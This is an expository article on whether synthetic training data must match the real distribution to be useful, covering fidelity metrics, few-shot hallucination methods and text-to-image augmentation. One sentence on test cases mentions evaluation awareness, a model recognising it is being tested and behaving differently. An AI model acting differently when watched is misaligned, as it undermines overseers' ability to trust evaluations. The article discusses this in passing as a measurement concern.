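# Whether synthetic training data must be faithful to the real distribution to be useful

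## What "faithful" and "useful" mean for synthetic training data

Synthetic data are generated by a program or a model rather than recorded from the world. In machine learning they are mainly used to train models. A developer who has too few labelled photographs, medical scans or conversations, or who may not share the ones she has, can train a model on artificial ones. The practice goes back at least to 1987, when the Navlab project used 1,200 artificial road images as one way of training a self-driving vehicle, and generated text is now routinely used in the later training of language models. People who build, regulate and study synthetic data disagree about whether the data must be faithful to reality to be useful, partly because "faithful" and "useful" each cover several properties that can vary independently.

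### Where synthetic data come from

A simulator models a process and records the outcome. For example, a rendering engine places a car in a street under a chosen light. Procedural programs follow a rule that doesn't model any real process, and they generate fractals, noise textures or strings in an invented grammar. Generative models, such as text-to-image systems and large language models, are neural networks trained on many real examples, and they can produce new ones. The simplest method is to transform a real example by cropping it, adding noise or replacing its caption.

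These sources differ in what ties them to reality. A generative model carries over the regularities and errors of its training data. A simulator contains what its designers knew to include. A fractal program has no tie to reality. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) instead classifies synthetic data by purpose: idealised data for benchmarks, real records obscured to protect privacy, data that imitate an existing dataset, and wholly invented training data meant only to improve learning.

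### Four properties under one name

Let P be the real distribution, meaning the inputs and labels a model meets in use, in their actual proportions. Let Q be the synthetic distribution, from which training data are generated. P can differ from the distribution of the real data a developer holds. If a model is developed with one hospital's records and deployed at a second hospital, P describes the second hospital's patients. A distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. P and Q can have the same support but different proportions, as when Q contains every breed of dog but mostly poodles. They can also have little support in common, and *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports evidence that this may be the usual case even with modern image generators.

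*Synthetic Data* (2022), a technical report from the Alan Turing Institute, defines fidelity as covering measures that compare the synthetic dataset directly with the real one, rather than through a model's performance on some task. At least four different things fit this definition.

Sample realism is how much a single generated example looks like a real one, which anyone can judge by looking at it. Distribution realism is how well the whole generated set matches the variety and proportions of real data, which can't be judged from a single example. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because a generator could produce a thousand flawless photographs of dogs that are all golden retrievers at sunset, and so lack the variety of real dog photographs. Coverage, the share of real examples with at least one generated example nearby, is narrower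 than distribution realism because it ignores proportions.

Finally, label correctness is whether a generated example carries the label it would have in reality, regardless of how realistic it looks. A text-to-image model given the word "crane" for a dataset of building machinery may return a perfectly realistic image of a bird. A simulator has an advantage here because it records which objects it places in the scene. With generative models, the labels are often generated too, and Offenhuber points out that such datasets tend to be too large for anyone to verify in detail.

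A classifier divides the space of possible inputs among its classes, and the surface where its answer changes is called the decision boundary. The classifier learns where to put this boundary from the labels, so a mislabeled image pushes it the wrong way even if the image is photorealistic, while a crude drawing with the right label can improve it.

### Counting density and coverage

Researchers often measure how closely generated images match real ones with two scores, density and coverage, from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020). A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie near each other. Each real image is then surrounded by a sphere that reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is a small number (the paper settles on five). Density is found by counting how many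 spheres each generated image falls into, adding up the counts, and dividing by k times the number of generated images, so it rises when generated images crowd into the neighbourhoods of real ones. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image.

In a toy example that shows how the scores behave, ten real photographs of dogs, two from each of five breeds, lie on a line. The first breed is at 0 and 1, the next at 10 and 11, and so on up to 40 and 41. With k = 1, every sphere has radius 1 because each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other one of its breed. We then add ten generated pictures in four different ways.

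| Where the ten generated pictures fall | Sphere hits in total | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One just outside each real photograph (−0.5, 1.5, 9.5, 11.5 and so on) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten between the first two photographs | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| One between the two photographs of each breed, the other five all in the first breed | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten at 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adamkiewicz and colleagues interpret high density with low coverage, as when all ten pictures fall within one breed, as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto a narrow region. Low values of both mean that the generated data lie far from the real data. The uneven set is more troubling because its coverage is perfect even though six of its ten pictures fall in the first breed, which makes up only a fifth of the real photographs. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*,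 Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) note that coverage misses such differences in proportion, and they give a small example in which density also misleads. With k = 2 and three generated points, two points near the middle of the real data fall into three spheres each and score 3/2, while a third, far from everything, scores 0. The average is 1, the same as for a perfect generator. Capping each point's score at 1 lowers the average to 2/3, which reveals the bad point.

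Naeem and colleagues prove that a perfect generator, for which P and Q are identical, has an expected density of 1, but its expected coverage depends on k and on the sample sizes. By their formula, expected coverage is only 10/19, or about 0.53, with ten real and ten generated points and k = 1. With 10,000 of each and k = 5, it is about 0.97. A coverage figure therefore means little without its settings. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) put density, coverage and ten other scores through simple checks with known answers, and every score failed many of them. None could reliably detect a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones. This matters because a classifier might learn from a small, consistent artefact. They advise against using any current score to decide whether a dataset is good in absolute terms. Comparing two generators under the same settings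 is safer but still risky.

"Diversity" also has two meanings. Training data described as class-diverse may have examples of one class that differ a good deal from each other (within-class variety), or it may have many distinct classes or tasks (class variety). A thousand images could be ten classes of a hundred images each or a hundred classes of ten. Coverage over a whole dataset does not distinguish the two kinds of variety. In the toy case, a coverage of 0.2 means poor within-class variety if the five pairs are breeds within the class "dog", but four missing classes if each breed is its own class. When Naeem and colleagues replaced more and more of a set of handwritten digits with zeros, coverage fell steadily because classes were missing.

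### What counts as useful

Fidelity has some generic measures based on statistical distance. Usefulness has no such common measure, according to *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), and the same data may work well for one task and badly for another. Researchers can still state which quantity they have measured.

The simplest measure of usefulness is synthetic-to-real accuracy, which is the accuracy on real data of a model trained only on synthetic data. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) uses this measure and compares only models trained on equal numbers of synthetic images, so that a larger training set isn't mistaken for a better one. The test is severe because there is no real training data to make up for flaws in the synthetic data.

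Most developers, however, have some real data and want to know how much adding synthetic data would help. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) defines a synthetic dataset as useful if adding it to the real data lowers the model's expected error on the true distribution. This is also the natural measure for few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new class from a few labelled examples, often one to sixteen. It can disagree with a measure based on training with synthetic data alone. In *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), models for estimating body pose did better on mixed data than on real data alone, while models trained only on synthetic data remained limited. Whether adding synthetic data helps or hurts can also depend on which examples are selected. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) reports that in a large advertising system, the full pool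 of synthetic examples made prediction error 0.211% worse than real data alone, while a pool selected by the paper's own filter made it 0.096% better.

A model is reliable if it performs well in use, including on rare cases and when conditions shift, and if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, predictions made with 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten. Reliability needs separate treatment because synthetic data might raise average accuracy without improving reliability, or while damaging it.

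Generated examples also serve as test cases, which are useful if a model's results on them predict its behaviour in use. An implausible case can make that prediction less reliable, because the model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

### Synthetic data as a stand-in, and synthetic data as variation

On one view, synthetic data are a substitute for real data, and their usefulness depends entirely on how closely the two match. Regulators tend to take this view. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) measures the utility of synthetic data by how accurate a proxy they are for the original. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in *Synthetic data* that the more closely synthetic data mimic real data, the more useful they are, and the more likely they are to reveal someone's personal information. *Six Levels of Privacy*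 (2024) makes the same general claim for finance. Vendors go further and promise that synthetic data can replace the original with no loss of analytical value.

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines that promise by checking what each use requires against known theorems and published cases, without new experiments. The first use is sharing, where a hospital that cannot release its records releases synthetic ones instead. Every analysis an outsider runs should come out about the same on both. Ordinary generative models can't guarantee this, because nobody knows which properties of the original data they preserved. A better generator can't fix the problem while also protecting patients. An attacker who gets accurate enough answers to roughly as many simple questions as there are people in a dataset can reconstruct most of their records, and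 data that were faithful in every respect would provide those answers. Synthetic data can still be faithful to a short list of statistics fixed in advance, as with the 2020 United States census, where the Census Bureau preserved chosen population counts and added calibrated noise.

When synthetic data are added to a training set, Kulynych and colleagues require only that they reduce the model's error on the target distribution, not that they replicate real data. For that, the source of the synthetic data must contain information about the target that the developer's own data lack. A generator trained only on the developer's data may smooth the decision boundary a little, but it will reproduce the gaps in those data; studies they cite found it comparable to, or modestly better than, simple methods such as repeating the rare records. A generator trained on outside data can help more. Ktena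 and colleagues trained image generators on external medical collections, including unlabelled images from the place of deployment, and obtained diagnostic models that performed more evenly across demographic groups and better at new sites. Checking whether synthetic data have helped requires labelled test data from the target, and a shortage of such data is often why people turned to synthetic data. However, a few hundred real examples may be enough for testing when training would take thousands.

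Their remaining case is statistical estimation, such as adding invented patients to a clinical trial, and synthetic data is least suited to it. Standard confidence intervals are no longer valid, and no test set can show whether the estimate improved, because the true effect of the treatment is unknown. Some procedures use real measurements to correct for the error, but they work only for certain kinds of estimate.

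The opposing view is that implausible data can train better models than realistic data. Offenhuber reports this claim from the machine-learning literature in a talk to scholars of science and technology, and contrasts it with the old rule of "garbage in, garbage out". The reasoning is that a realistic dataset reproduces accidental correlations in the real world, and a model will rely on them. The same reasoning holds that if the designer varies everything (lighting, texture, position) across its full range, only the features that matter stay constant. Tobin and colleagues hoped in 2017 that, if simulated scenes differed enough from one another, reality would appear to a model as "just another variation". This approach deliberately gives up realistic proportions. For example, Microsoft's Face Synthetics, a set of rendered 3D characters with randomised features, expressions and lighting, is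 meant to maximise diversity rather than represent a population accurately. For Offenhuber, the quality of such data depends on what they do rather than what they represent, so the requirement to match the world shifts from the data to the trained model.

His talk presents no experiment, and one of his examples supports both sides of the question. If a vision system fails on people in hats, he says, one has to paint hats onto the training images. The painted hats need not look convincing, but someone had to know that people wear hats, which is knowledge of P.

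The Turing Institute report takes a milder position between these views, that in some settings fidelity can fall without reducing usefulness. The two stronger views can be tested against each other by making synthetic examples less realistic but more varied, while keeping their number fixed and their labels correct. Accuracy on real data should fall as the match worsens if synthetic data serve as a stand-in for real data, but it may rise if variation matters more. Researchers have reported classifiers that improved after training on obviously unrealistic examples. They have also reported model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

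## Few-shot classifiers trained on generated examples that do not look real

A few-shot classifier learns from so few labelled examples that a single extra one can move its decision boundary a long way. Few-shot learning is therefore a good setting for asking whether an added example must be realistic to help. A toy case with one-dimensional data shows why an example can help without being realistic.

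### Moving a boundary with impossible points

Suppose every object is a single number. Objects of class A are spread evenly between −2 and 2, objects of class B are spread evenly between 2 and 6, and the two classes are equally common, so the correct boundary is at 2. A classifier is trained on one example of each class, an A at 1.5 and a B at 4.5, and assigns each new object to the class whose mean is nearer. With one example per class, each mean is just that example, so the boundary falls halfway between them, at 3. The classifier mislabels every B between 2 and 3, a quarter of the class, as an A. We then add one generated example to each class.

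| Added to A | Added to B | Class means (A, B) | Boundary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 1.5, 4.5 | 3.0 | 87.5% |
| 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.45, 4.55 | 3.0 | 87.5% |
| −4.5 | 6.5 | −1.5, 5.5 | 2.0 | 100% |
| −4.5 | 12.5 | −1.5, 8.5 | 3.5 | 81.25% |
| −1.5 | 3.5 | 0, 4 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2.0, sides reversed | 0% |

The near-copies at 1.4 and 4.6 are realistic, but they add no information and leave the boundary where it was. The points −4.5 and 6.5 put the boundary exactly where it belongs, although no real object has either value. The realistic pair −1.5 and 3.5 does just as well, while the impossible pair −4.5 and 12.5 moves the boundary to 3.5 and makes the classifier worse than it is with no generated examples, so impossibility isn't what helps. If a is the point added to A and b the point added to B, the boundary lies at (6 + a + b)/4, so any pair that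 sums to 2 puts it in the right place. The last row swaps the labels on the realistic pair, which leaves the boundary at 2.0 but makes every answer wrong.

Choosing −4.5 and 6.5 requires knowing that the boundary belongs at 2.0, and one example of each class isn't enough to work that out. Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups tried to get this kind of knowledge from other classes that had plenty of real images. Large pretrained models have since displaced these groups' systems, but the experiments still bear on whether generated examples need to be realistic.

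### Borrowing variation from familiar classes

A classifier that has seen one photograph of a rare bird, perched on a branch, may wrongly learn that such birds are always perched. Photographs of other species show how a perched bird differs from a flying one, and Hariharan and Girshick (2016), in *Low-shot Visual Recognition by Shrinking and Hallucinating Features*, tried to apply such differences to new classes by analogy. An image-recognition network represents each picture as a list of numbers, called its features. Their method gives a small neural network the features of two examples of a familiar class, z1 and z2, and one example of a new class, x. The small network outputs the features of a fourth example, meant to differ from x as z2 differs from z1.

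To train this network, Hariharan and Girshick grouped the images of each familiar class into 100 clusters and searched for pairs of clusters in one class that differed in a similar direction to pairs in another. Some pairs showed whole and cut fruit, and others showed machines with and without a person operating them. But when they generated examples for a new class, they took the change from a randomly chosen familiar class, so the network could apply the change from whole to cut fruit to a bird.

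They tested the method on photographs from a 1,000-category version of ImageNet. The final test had 196 familiar classes with many images each and 311 new classes with one to twenty images each. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose true class is among the classifier's five best guesses. With one real example per new class, the generated examples raised top-5 accuracy on those classes from 14.1% to 29.7%. With five real examples per new class, the generated examples made almost no difference (56.2% without them, 56.1% with them).

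Much of the one-shot gain probably came from offsetting the classifier's bias towards familiar classes, rather than from better knowledge of what the new classes look like. A classifier trained on many images of familiar classes and a single image of a new one tends to favour the familiar classes, and in this test it had to choose among all 507. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Low-Shot Learning from Imaginary Data*, repeated the method with a stronger baseline and restricted the choice to new classes. One-shot accuracy rose only from 38.4% to 40.7%, and with five real examples the generated ones lowered it from 64.8% to 62.0%. They concluded that the analogies mainly made the classifier resilient to miscalibration, in this case that bias.

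### Training a generator to be useful

Wang and colleagues designed their generator to produce examples useful for learning a classifier, arguing that the criterion is "neither diversity nor realism". Image generators of the time captured only part of the variety in their training data, and the variation that helps a classifier might differ from the variation a generator learns when trained to make convincing images.

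They therefore trained the generator, G, on classification itself. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system practises on many small learning problems so that it can later learn new classes from few examples. One practice round, called an episode, has five steps:

1. Draw some familiar classes, and from each a few training images and some separate test images.
2. For a training image x, draw a random vector z and compute G(x, z), a generated example that keeps the label of x. Repeat until each class has a set number of examples.
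3. Build a classifier from the real and generated examples together.
4. Measure the classifier's loss, a score for how wrong its answers are, on the real test images.
5. Trace that loss back through the classifier to the generated examples, and adjust the parameters of both the classifier and G to reduce it.

One of the classifiers they used, the prototypical network, assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean, as in the one-dimensional example. There, moving either added point left by 0.4 moves the boundary left by 0.1. A similar calculation works back through the class means to find how G's output should change to reduce the loss. After training, G stays fixed and generates extra examples for classes it was not trained on.

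This procedure does not reward a generated example for resembling a real one, but the test images in step 4 are real, so the real distribution still determines what G learns. The method also assumes that new classes vary in roughly the same ways as the familiar ones.

G turns one list of image features into another and does not produce pictures. Wang and colleagues computed the features of all images in advance because an episode with 100 classes and ten images of each would not have fitted in memory. Nobody can tell whether a list of features is realistic by looking at it. The experiment shows that a generator can help without anyone checking whether individual examples are realistic, but it does not compare realistic examples with unrealistic ones.

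With one real example per new class, the generator raised the top-5 accuracy of prototypical networks from 39.3% to 45.0%. Prototype matching networks, a variant that adjusts the class means to the classes under comparison, improved from 43.3% to 45.8%. With twenty real examples per class, the gains were 2.6 and 0.4 points. The standard deviations were around 0.2 points, much smaller than the one-shot gains.

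Miscalibration also complicates these results. When prototypical networks chose among both familiar and new classes, generated examples raised one-shot accuracy by 7.4 points, from 49.5% to 56.9%. Wang and colleagues then corrected the bias towards familiar classes by tuning the assumed probability that an image belongs to a new class. The gain shrank to 2 points, from 53.6% to 55.6%. They inferred that part of the benefit is resilience to miscalibration, which a developer can get with less effort by tuning that probability, if she has spare classes to tune it on. The rise from 39.3% to 45.0% does not depend on this bias, because the classifier was choosing only among new classes.

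Further comparisons show that training G matters, not just having more examples. Adding random Gaussian noise to the features of real examples helped a little in some settings but often lowered accuracy considerably, and it stayed at least 3 points behind the trained generator. An untrained G and a G trained only on Hariharan and Girshick's analogies both lowered accuracy significantly. The evidence about variety is harder to interpret. Fixing z, so that each real image yielded only one distinct generated example, had a very small negative effect. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that G's outputs were usefully diverse, but also described those outputs as still fairly clustered.

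In a two-dimensional plot of the features, G's examples matched the real classes more closely than the Gaussian examples did and gathered near the boundaries between classes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the plotting method can distort distances, but the plot suggests that a generator with no instruction to imitate real data may still produce examples close to it because those examples are useful.

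*Tensor feature hallucination for few-shot learning* (2021) extended the approach. One or two generated features per class added about 4 points to one-shot accuracy, and accuracy did not fall even with a thousand per class. *Embedding Hallucination for Few-Shot Language Fine-tuning* (2022) applied the approach to text, using a generator to produce artificial sentence features for a given label.

### Fused pictures and convincing pictures

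Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Image Deformation Meta-Networks for One-Shot Learning*, also trained a generator through the classifier's loss, but theirs produces visibly unreal pictures. It takes the single real picture of a new class and a partner picture from a familiar class, and cuts each into a grid of nine patches. It then blends each pair of patches with its own weight w, so each resulting patch is w times the original plus (1 − w) times the partner. A neural network computes the nine weights from both pictures, and the result keeps the original's label.

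The partner comes from a gallery of ten pictures per familiar class. The current classifier ranks these pictures by how likely each is to belong to the new class, and the method draws one at random from the top 2%. For a vase, the partners included a jellyfish, an oboe, a garbage bin and a soup pot. For a golden retriever, they were poodles and walker hounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the same 311 new ImageNet classes, with one real picture of each, and then changed one component at a time.

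| Added to the one real picture | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2% |
| Fused pictures from the full method | 51.0% |
| Fused pictures with random weights | 38.0% |
| Fused pictures with partners drawn at random | 39.3% |
| Partner pictures alone, without fusing | 37.8% |
| Pictures fused as a whole, with one weight | 39.3% |
| Pictures fused pixel by pixel | 39.0% |

The full method also beat Wang and colleagues' best one-shot result on this test, which was 45.8%. It added eight fused pictures to each real one, so eight-ninths of every class mean came from visibly artificial images. When Chen and colleagues left out the fused pictures at the test stage, accuracy was 39.1%, which suggests that the gain came from the pictures themselves and not from better features learned during training. On miniImageNet, a smaller benchmark in which the classifier chooses among five classes, one-shot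 accuracy rose from 52.54% to 59.14%. With twenty real pictures per ImageNet class, the benefit shrank to 0.4 points.

Pictures fused with random weights also look unreal, and they lowered accuracy slightly. As in the one-dimensional example, an unrealistic example helps only if it falls in the right place. The failure of random partners suggests that the right place depends on real information, because the partner must share something with the new class, such as the rounded shape of a soup pot and a vase. This result fits well with Kulynych and colleagues' condition for useful augmentation, that the generator must contribute information the developer's own data lack.

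More convincing generated images can be less useful for training. In *Meta-Reinforced Synthetic Data for One-Shot Fine-Grained Visual Recognition*, Tsutsui, Fu and Crandall (2019) tried to distinguish bird species, five at a time, from one photograph of each. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, an image generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The researchers adjusted a few of BigGAN's parameters until it reproduced a given photograph, then slightly altered its random input to produce variants, such as a fatter version of the same bird. The results often looked good, though some failed completely.

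Adding one such variant per photograph lowered a prototypical network's accuracy from 81.73% to 79.40% on one dataset of bird photographs and from 87.91% to 85.40% on another. Adding a mirror image of each photograph instead raised accuracy to 82.66% and 88.55%. Tsutsui and colleagues then fused each variant with its original photograph on a nine-patch grid, using learned weights as Chen and colleagues had done. Adding these fused images raised accuracy to 84.13% and 89.19%, with margins of error of about 0.6 points.

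Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that GANs over-represent the most frequent patterns in their training data, and they note that a detail as small as a beak can separate two species. If the generator changes the beak, the image may look realistic but show a different species from its label. Fusing the generated image with the real photograph would help because some patches still come from the photograph. This explanation fits the results, but they did not check how many of the generated birds still belonged to their labeled species.

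The method also stopped helping when it added too many fused pictures per photograph. Accuracy on the first collection was 83.45% with two fused pictures per photograph and 80.99% with three, which was lower than with none. With five real photographs of each species, adding fused pictures raised accuracy only from 92.97% to 93.09%.

### Generated examples that belong to no class

The methods so far assign each generated example to a real class, but generated examples can also help when they belong to none. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, studied semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In their setting, the discriminator of a GAN is also the classifier, and it sorts inputs into K real classes and one class for fakes. It is trained to choose the right class for labelled examples,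 any real class for unlabelled examples, and "fake" for generated ones. Earlier researchers had been puzzled to find that generators with better-looking images produced worse classifiers under this scheme.

Dai and colleagues prove that a perfect generator adds nothing to this form of training, and that the unlabelled data then add nothing either. If generated and real examples have exactly the same distribution, any input is as likely to be fake as real, and the best the discriminator can do is to give "fake" a probability of one half everywhere. Any classifier with enough capacity can do this by scaling its probabilities for the real classes to sum to one half, without changing their proportions. A classifier with a badly placed boundary between cats and dogs therefore scores as well on the unlabelled and generated data as one with a perfect boundary. The theorem doesn't show that a perfect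 generator does harm.

Dai and colleagues use the term "complement generator" for one that produces examples only where real ones are rare, including the gaps between classes. They argue by contradiction that training with such a generator makes the boundary between classes run through those gaps. The discriminator gives every input a score for each real class, and the score for "fake" is always zero. After successful training, every real example has a positive score for at least one real class, and no generated example has a positive score for any. Suppose the discriminator misclassified a real cat as a dog. The cat would then have a positive "dog" score, as does some labelled dog. Because the scores are linear in the features, every point on the straight line between the two would also have a positive "dog" score. But that line crosses a gap full of generated examples, where no score is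 positive, so the discriminator cannot have misclassified the cat.

The proof assumes that there is a gap between classes and that every dense region of real data contains at least one labelled example. If classes touch in feature space, as A and B do at 2.0 on the line, there is no gap for the generated examples to fill. These examples are also correctly labelled as fake. The theorem therefore supports using generated examples that do not match the real distribution, but it depends on correct labels and on knowing where the real data lie.

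Dai and colleagues started from feature matching, an existing method that only requires the average features of generated images to match those of real ones. They added a term that rewards variety and, for some datasets, one that penalises images in regions where real images are common. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the number of misclassified test digits fell from 85.0 to 79.5. With 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, the error rate fell from 6.83% to 4.25%, and with 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, it fell from 16.14% to 14.41%.

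Only the experiments on digits really test whether unrealistic examples are better. On the house numbers, variety alone reduced the error to 4.63%, and penalising realistic images made little difference (4.25% without the penalty, 4.19% with it) because few of the generated images were realistic. Dai and colleagues left the penalty out on CIFAR-10. On the digits, where the original generator was highly realistic, errors fell steadily from 85.0 to 77.7 as they penalised more of the realistic output. The theory predicts this trend, but results for the same setting varied by six to twelve errors between runs. Overall, the experiments are better evidence that variety helps than that unrealistic examples do.

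*MetaGAN* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2018) brought the "fake" class into few-shot learning, with a generator that adapts to each task, and argued that this sharpens the decision boundary. *Meta-DM* (2023) used a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many text-to-image systems, and outperformed MetaGAN under the same conditions. *Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) combines two generators. One produces realistic labeled images, which the classifier learns from as it would from real ones, and the other produces bad images that push the boundary into the gaps between classes. Together they improved on earlier semi-supervised results, so Dai and colleagues' theorem is no reason to avoid realistic examples that have class labels.

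### What replaced these methods

By 2019 the advantage of elaborate few-shot methods was shrinking. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) compares several of them on networks of increasing depth. On a dataset of bird images, the differences between methods narrowed as the networks got deeper. On miniImageNet with five examples per class, a plain baseline with a deep network beat some of the meta-learning methods.

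Vision-language models then changed the problem, because a model such as CLIP, trained on a web-scale collection of captioned images, can recognise a class from its name alone. *TOFA* (2025) describes zero-shot and few-shot classification without task-specific fine-tuning as a standard ability of such models. In *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP's top prediction is correct for 66.7% of ImageNet images without any labelled examples. After training on one example per class for some of the classes, using a method called BitFit that changes only a small part of the network, it reaches 77.8% on those classes and 77.2% on classes without examples. These figures aren't comparable with the 2018 benchmark, because they count only the top prediction and because CLIP's training data probably included many of the "new" classes. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language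 Models* (2026) leaves the pretrained networks unchanged, trains only simple classifiers on their features, and treats text as one more example of a class. With such a model, a developer who has one photograph of a perched bird no longer needs a generator to supply the bird in flight, because the model's training photographs already include many flying birds.

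## Few-shot training with text-to-image models: closeness to real images or variety

CLIP recognises many classes from their names, but it does poorly on specialised ones. In *DataDream* (Kim, Bader and colleagues, 2024), it identified the correct aircraft model in only 23.8% of photographs. A developer with sixteen photographs of each aircraft model could generate more with a text-to-image model and train on those too. The hallucination networks of 2018 and 2019 learned from the classifier's errors which examples would help it. A text-to-image model learns only to match pictures to captions, so the developer has to decide what to ask for. Some researchers aim for images as close as possible to the few real ones, while others aim for variety and accept some poor images.

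### From a prompt to a training image

Text-to-image diffusion models train on captioned photographs with varying amounts of random noise added, and learn to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strictly the image follows the prompt, and lower values give more varied images. Most of the experiments below used version 1.4 or 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. The version matters because classifiers trained on images from some newer, more photorealistic generators perform worse.

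The simplest way to get training images is to prompt with the class name, as in "a photo of a clothes iron", and use that name as the label. As with the word "crane", the label is wrong when the image doesn't match the intended meaning of the name. Stable Diffusion often returned lumps of metal when prompted for clothes irons, and it returned sunbeams, stingrays and men when prompted for a "ray".

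A second method partly covers a real photograph with noise, which the generator then removes. The result is nearly a copy of the photograph if little noise is added, and only roughly resembles it if a lot is added. *Is Synthetic Data from Generative Models Ready for Image Recognition?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses this method.

Developers can also fine-tune the generator on the real photographs, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so a layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B and A have an inner dimension of 16, the developer trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

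Finally, a classifier such as CLIP can filter the output by discarding images it assigns to another class. This removes some mislabelled images but may also remove correctly labelled ones that look unusual.

### Fitting the generator to the real images

DataDream fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on sixteen photographs per class, with either one set of LoRA weights for the whole dataset or a separate set for each class. It then generates 500 images per class. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these images, with and without the real photographs, and compared DataDream with He and colleagues' method and DISEF. Both of these start from noised photographs, and DISEF also uses captions of other photographs to diversify its output. All three methods used the same version of Stable Diffusion.

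The table averages results over nine datasets, ranging from pets to satellite images. It omits a tenth dataset, of textures, because Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025) found an error in how DataDream's code split it into training and test images (*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*).

| Source of generated images | Generated images only | Generated and real images |
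|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.3% |
| Noised photographs (He and colleagues) | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| Noised photographs with varied captions (DISEF) | 72.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned generator (DataDream, one set of weights) | 85.0% | 87.6% |

Fitting the generator matters a great deal when the training set has no real images, but much less when it does. Most of the gain that remains with real images comes from two datasets. Adding DataDream's images to the real ones raised accuracy from 59.3% to 72.3% on aircraft and from 87.5% to 92.4% on cars, but by an average of less than half a point on the other seven datasets.

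On aircraft, the generated images alone gave 71.2%, compared with 59.3% for the photographs used to fit the generator. The extra information presumably came from the many aircraft images in Stable Diffusion's original training data, which would meet Kulynych and colleagues' condition for useful augmentation. On satellite images, which are probably rarer in that data, the generated images alone gave 80.3%, compared with 93.5% for the real ones.

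A generator fitted to a few real images also copies their incidental features, so its output can be close to the developer's data but not to P. DataDream's pictures of Spitfires reproduced a black border from the bottom of the dataset's photographs. When fitted to a single black-and-white photograph, the version with separate weights for each class produced only black-and-white aircraft.

*LoFT* (Kim, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) fits the generator even more tightly by training a separate set of LoRA weights on each photograph until the generator reproduces that photograph and little else. To make a new image, it adds λ times the weights for one photograph to (1 − λ) times the weights for another of the same class. At λ = 1 the generator makes near-copies of the first photograph, and at λ = 0.5 it combines features of both.

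Closeness to the real images achieves little by itself. When Kim and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 500,000 images generated from sixteen photographs of each ImageNet class, accuracy rose from 30.85% at λ = 1, where the images were near-copies, to 39.18% at λ = 0.7 and 45.41% at λ = 0.5. Adding more images also helped less when they were near-copies. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 raised accuracy by about 8 points at λ = 1 and 16 at λ = 0.5.

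When CLIP was fine-tuned instead, LoFT's advantage over looser methods depended heavily on the dataset. One of those methods captions each real photograph and uses the caption as a prompt, without fitting the generator to the photographs.

| Dataset | Prompts from captions | LoFT |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Food | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Scenes | 73.9% | 75.5% |
| Flowers | 72.3% | 98.0% |
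| Satellite images | 46.6% | 86.8% |
| Aircraft | 26.6% | 66.1% |

Fitting the generator to real images barely helps with food, because Stable Diffusion already associates the names with the right dishes. It helps a great deal with aircraft, where the generator may draw a generic airliner when the prompt asks for a DHC-8-100. That image has the wrong label, so much of the apparent benefit of realism for aircraft may come from correct labels.

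### Widening the output

In *Diversity is Definitely Needed*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers only on synthetic images. They generated as many images per class as the original datasets contain, shrank them to the original size (32 by 32 pixels for the two CIFAR datasets), and trained a standard network from scratch. They then changed the prompts or settings to increase variety, without trying to make the images more realistic.

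| How they generated the images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An image of a" and the class name | 60.5% | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Class name alone | 62.3% | 26.4% | – |
| Several styles, such as painting, poster and stick figure | 68.0% | 32.6% | 35.7% |
| Random guidance scale | 72.9% | 31.2% | 40.2% |
| All of these together | 81.0% | 45.6% | 39.9% |

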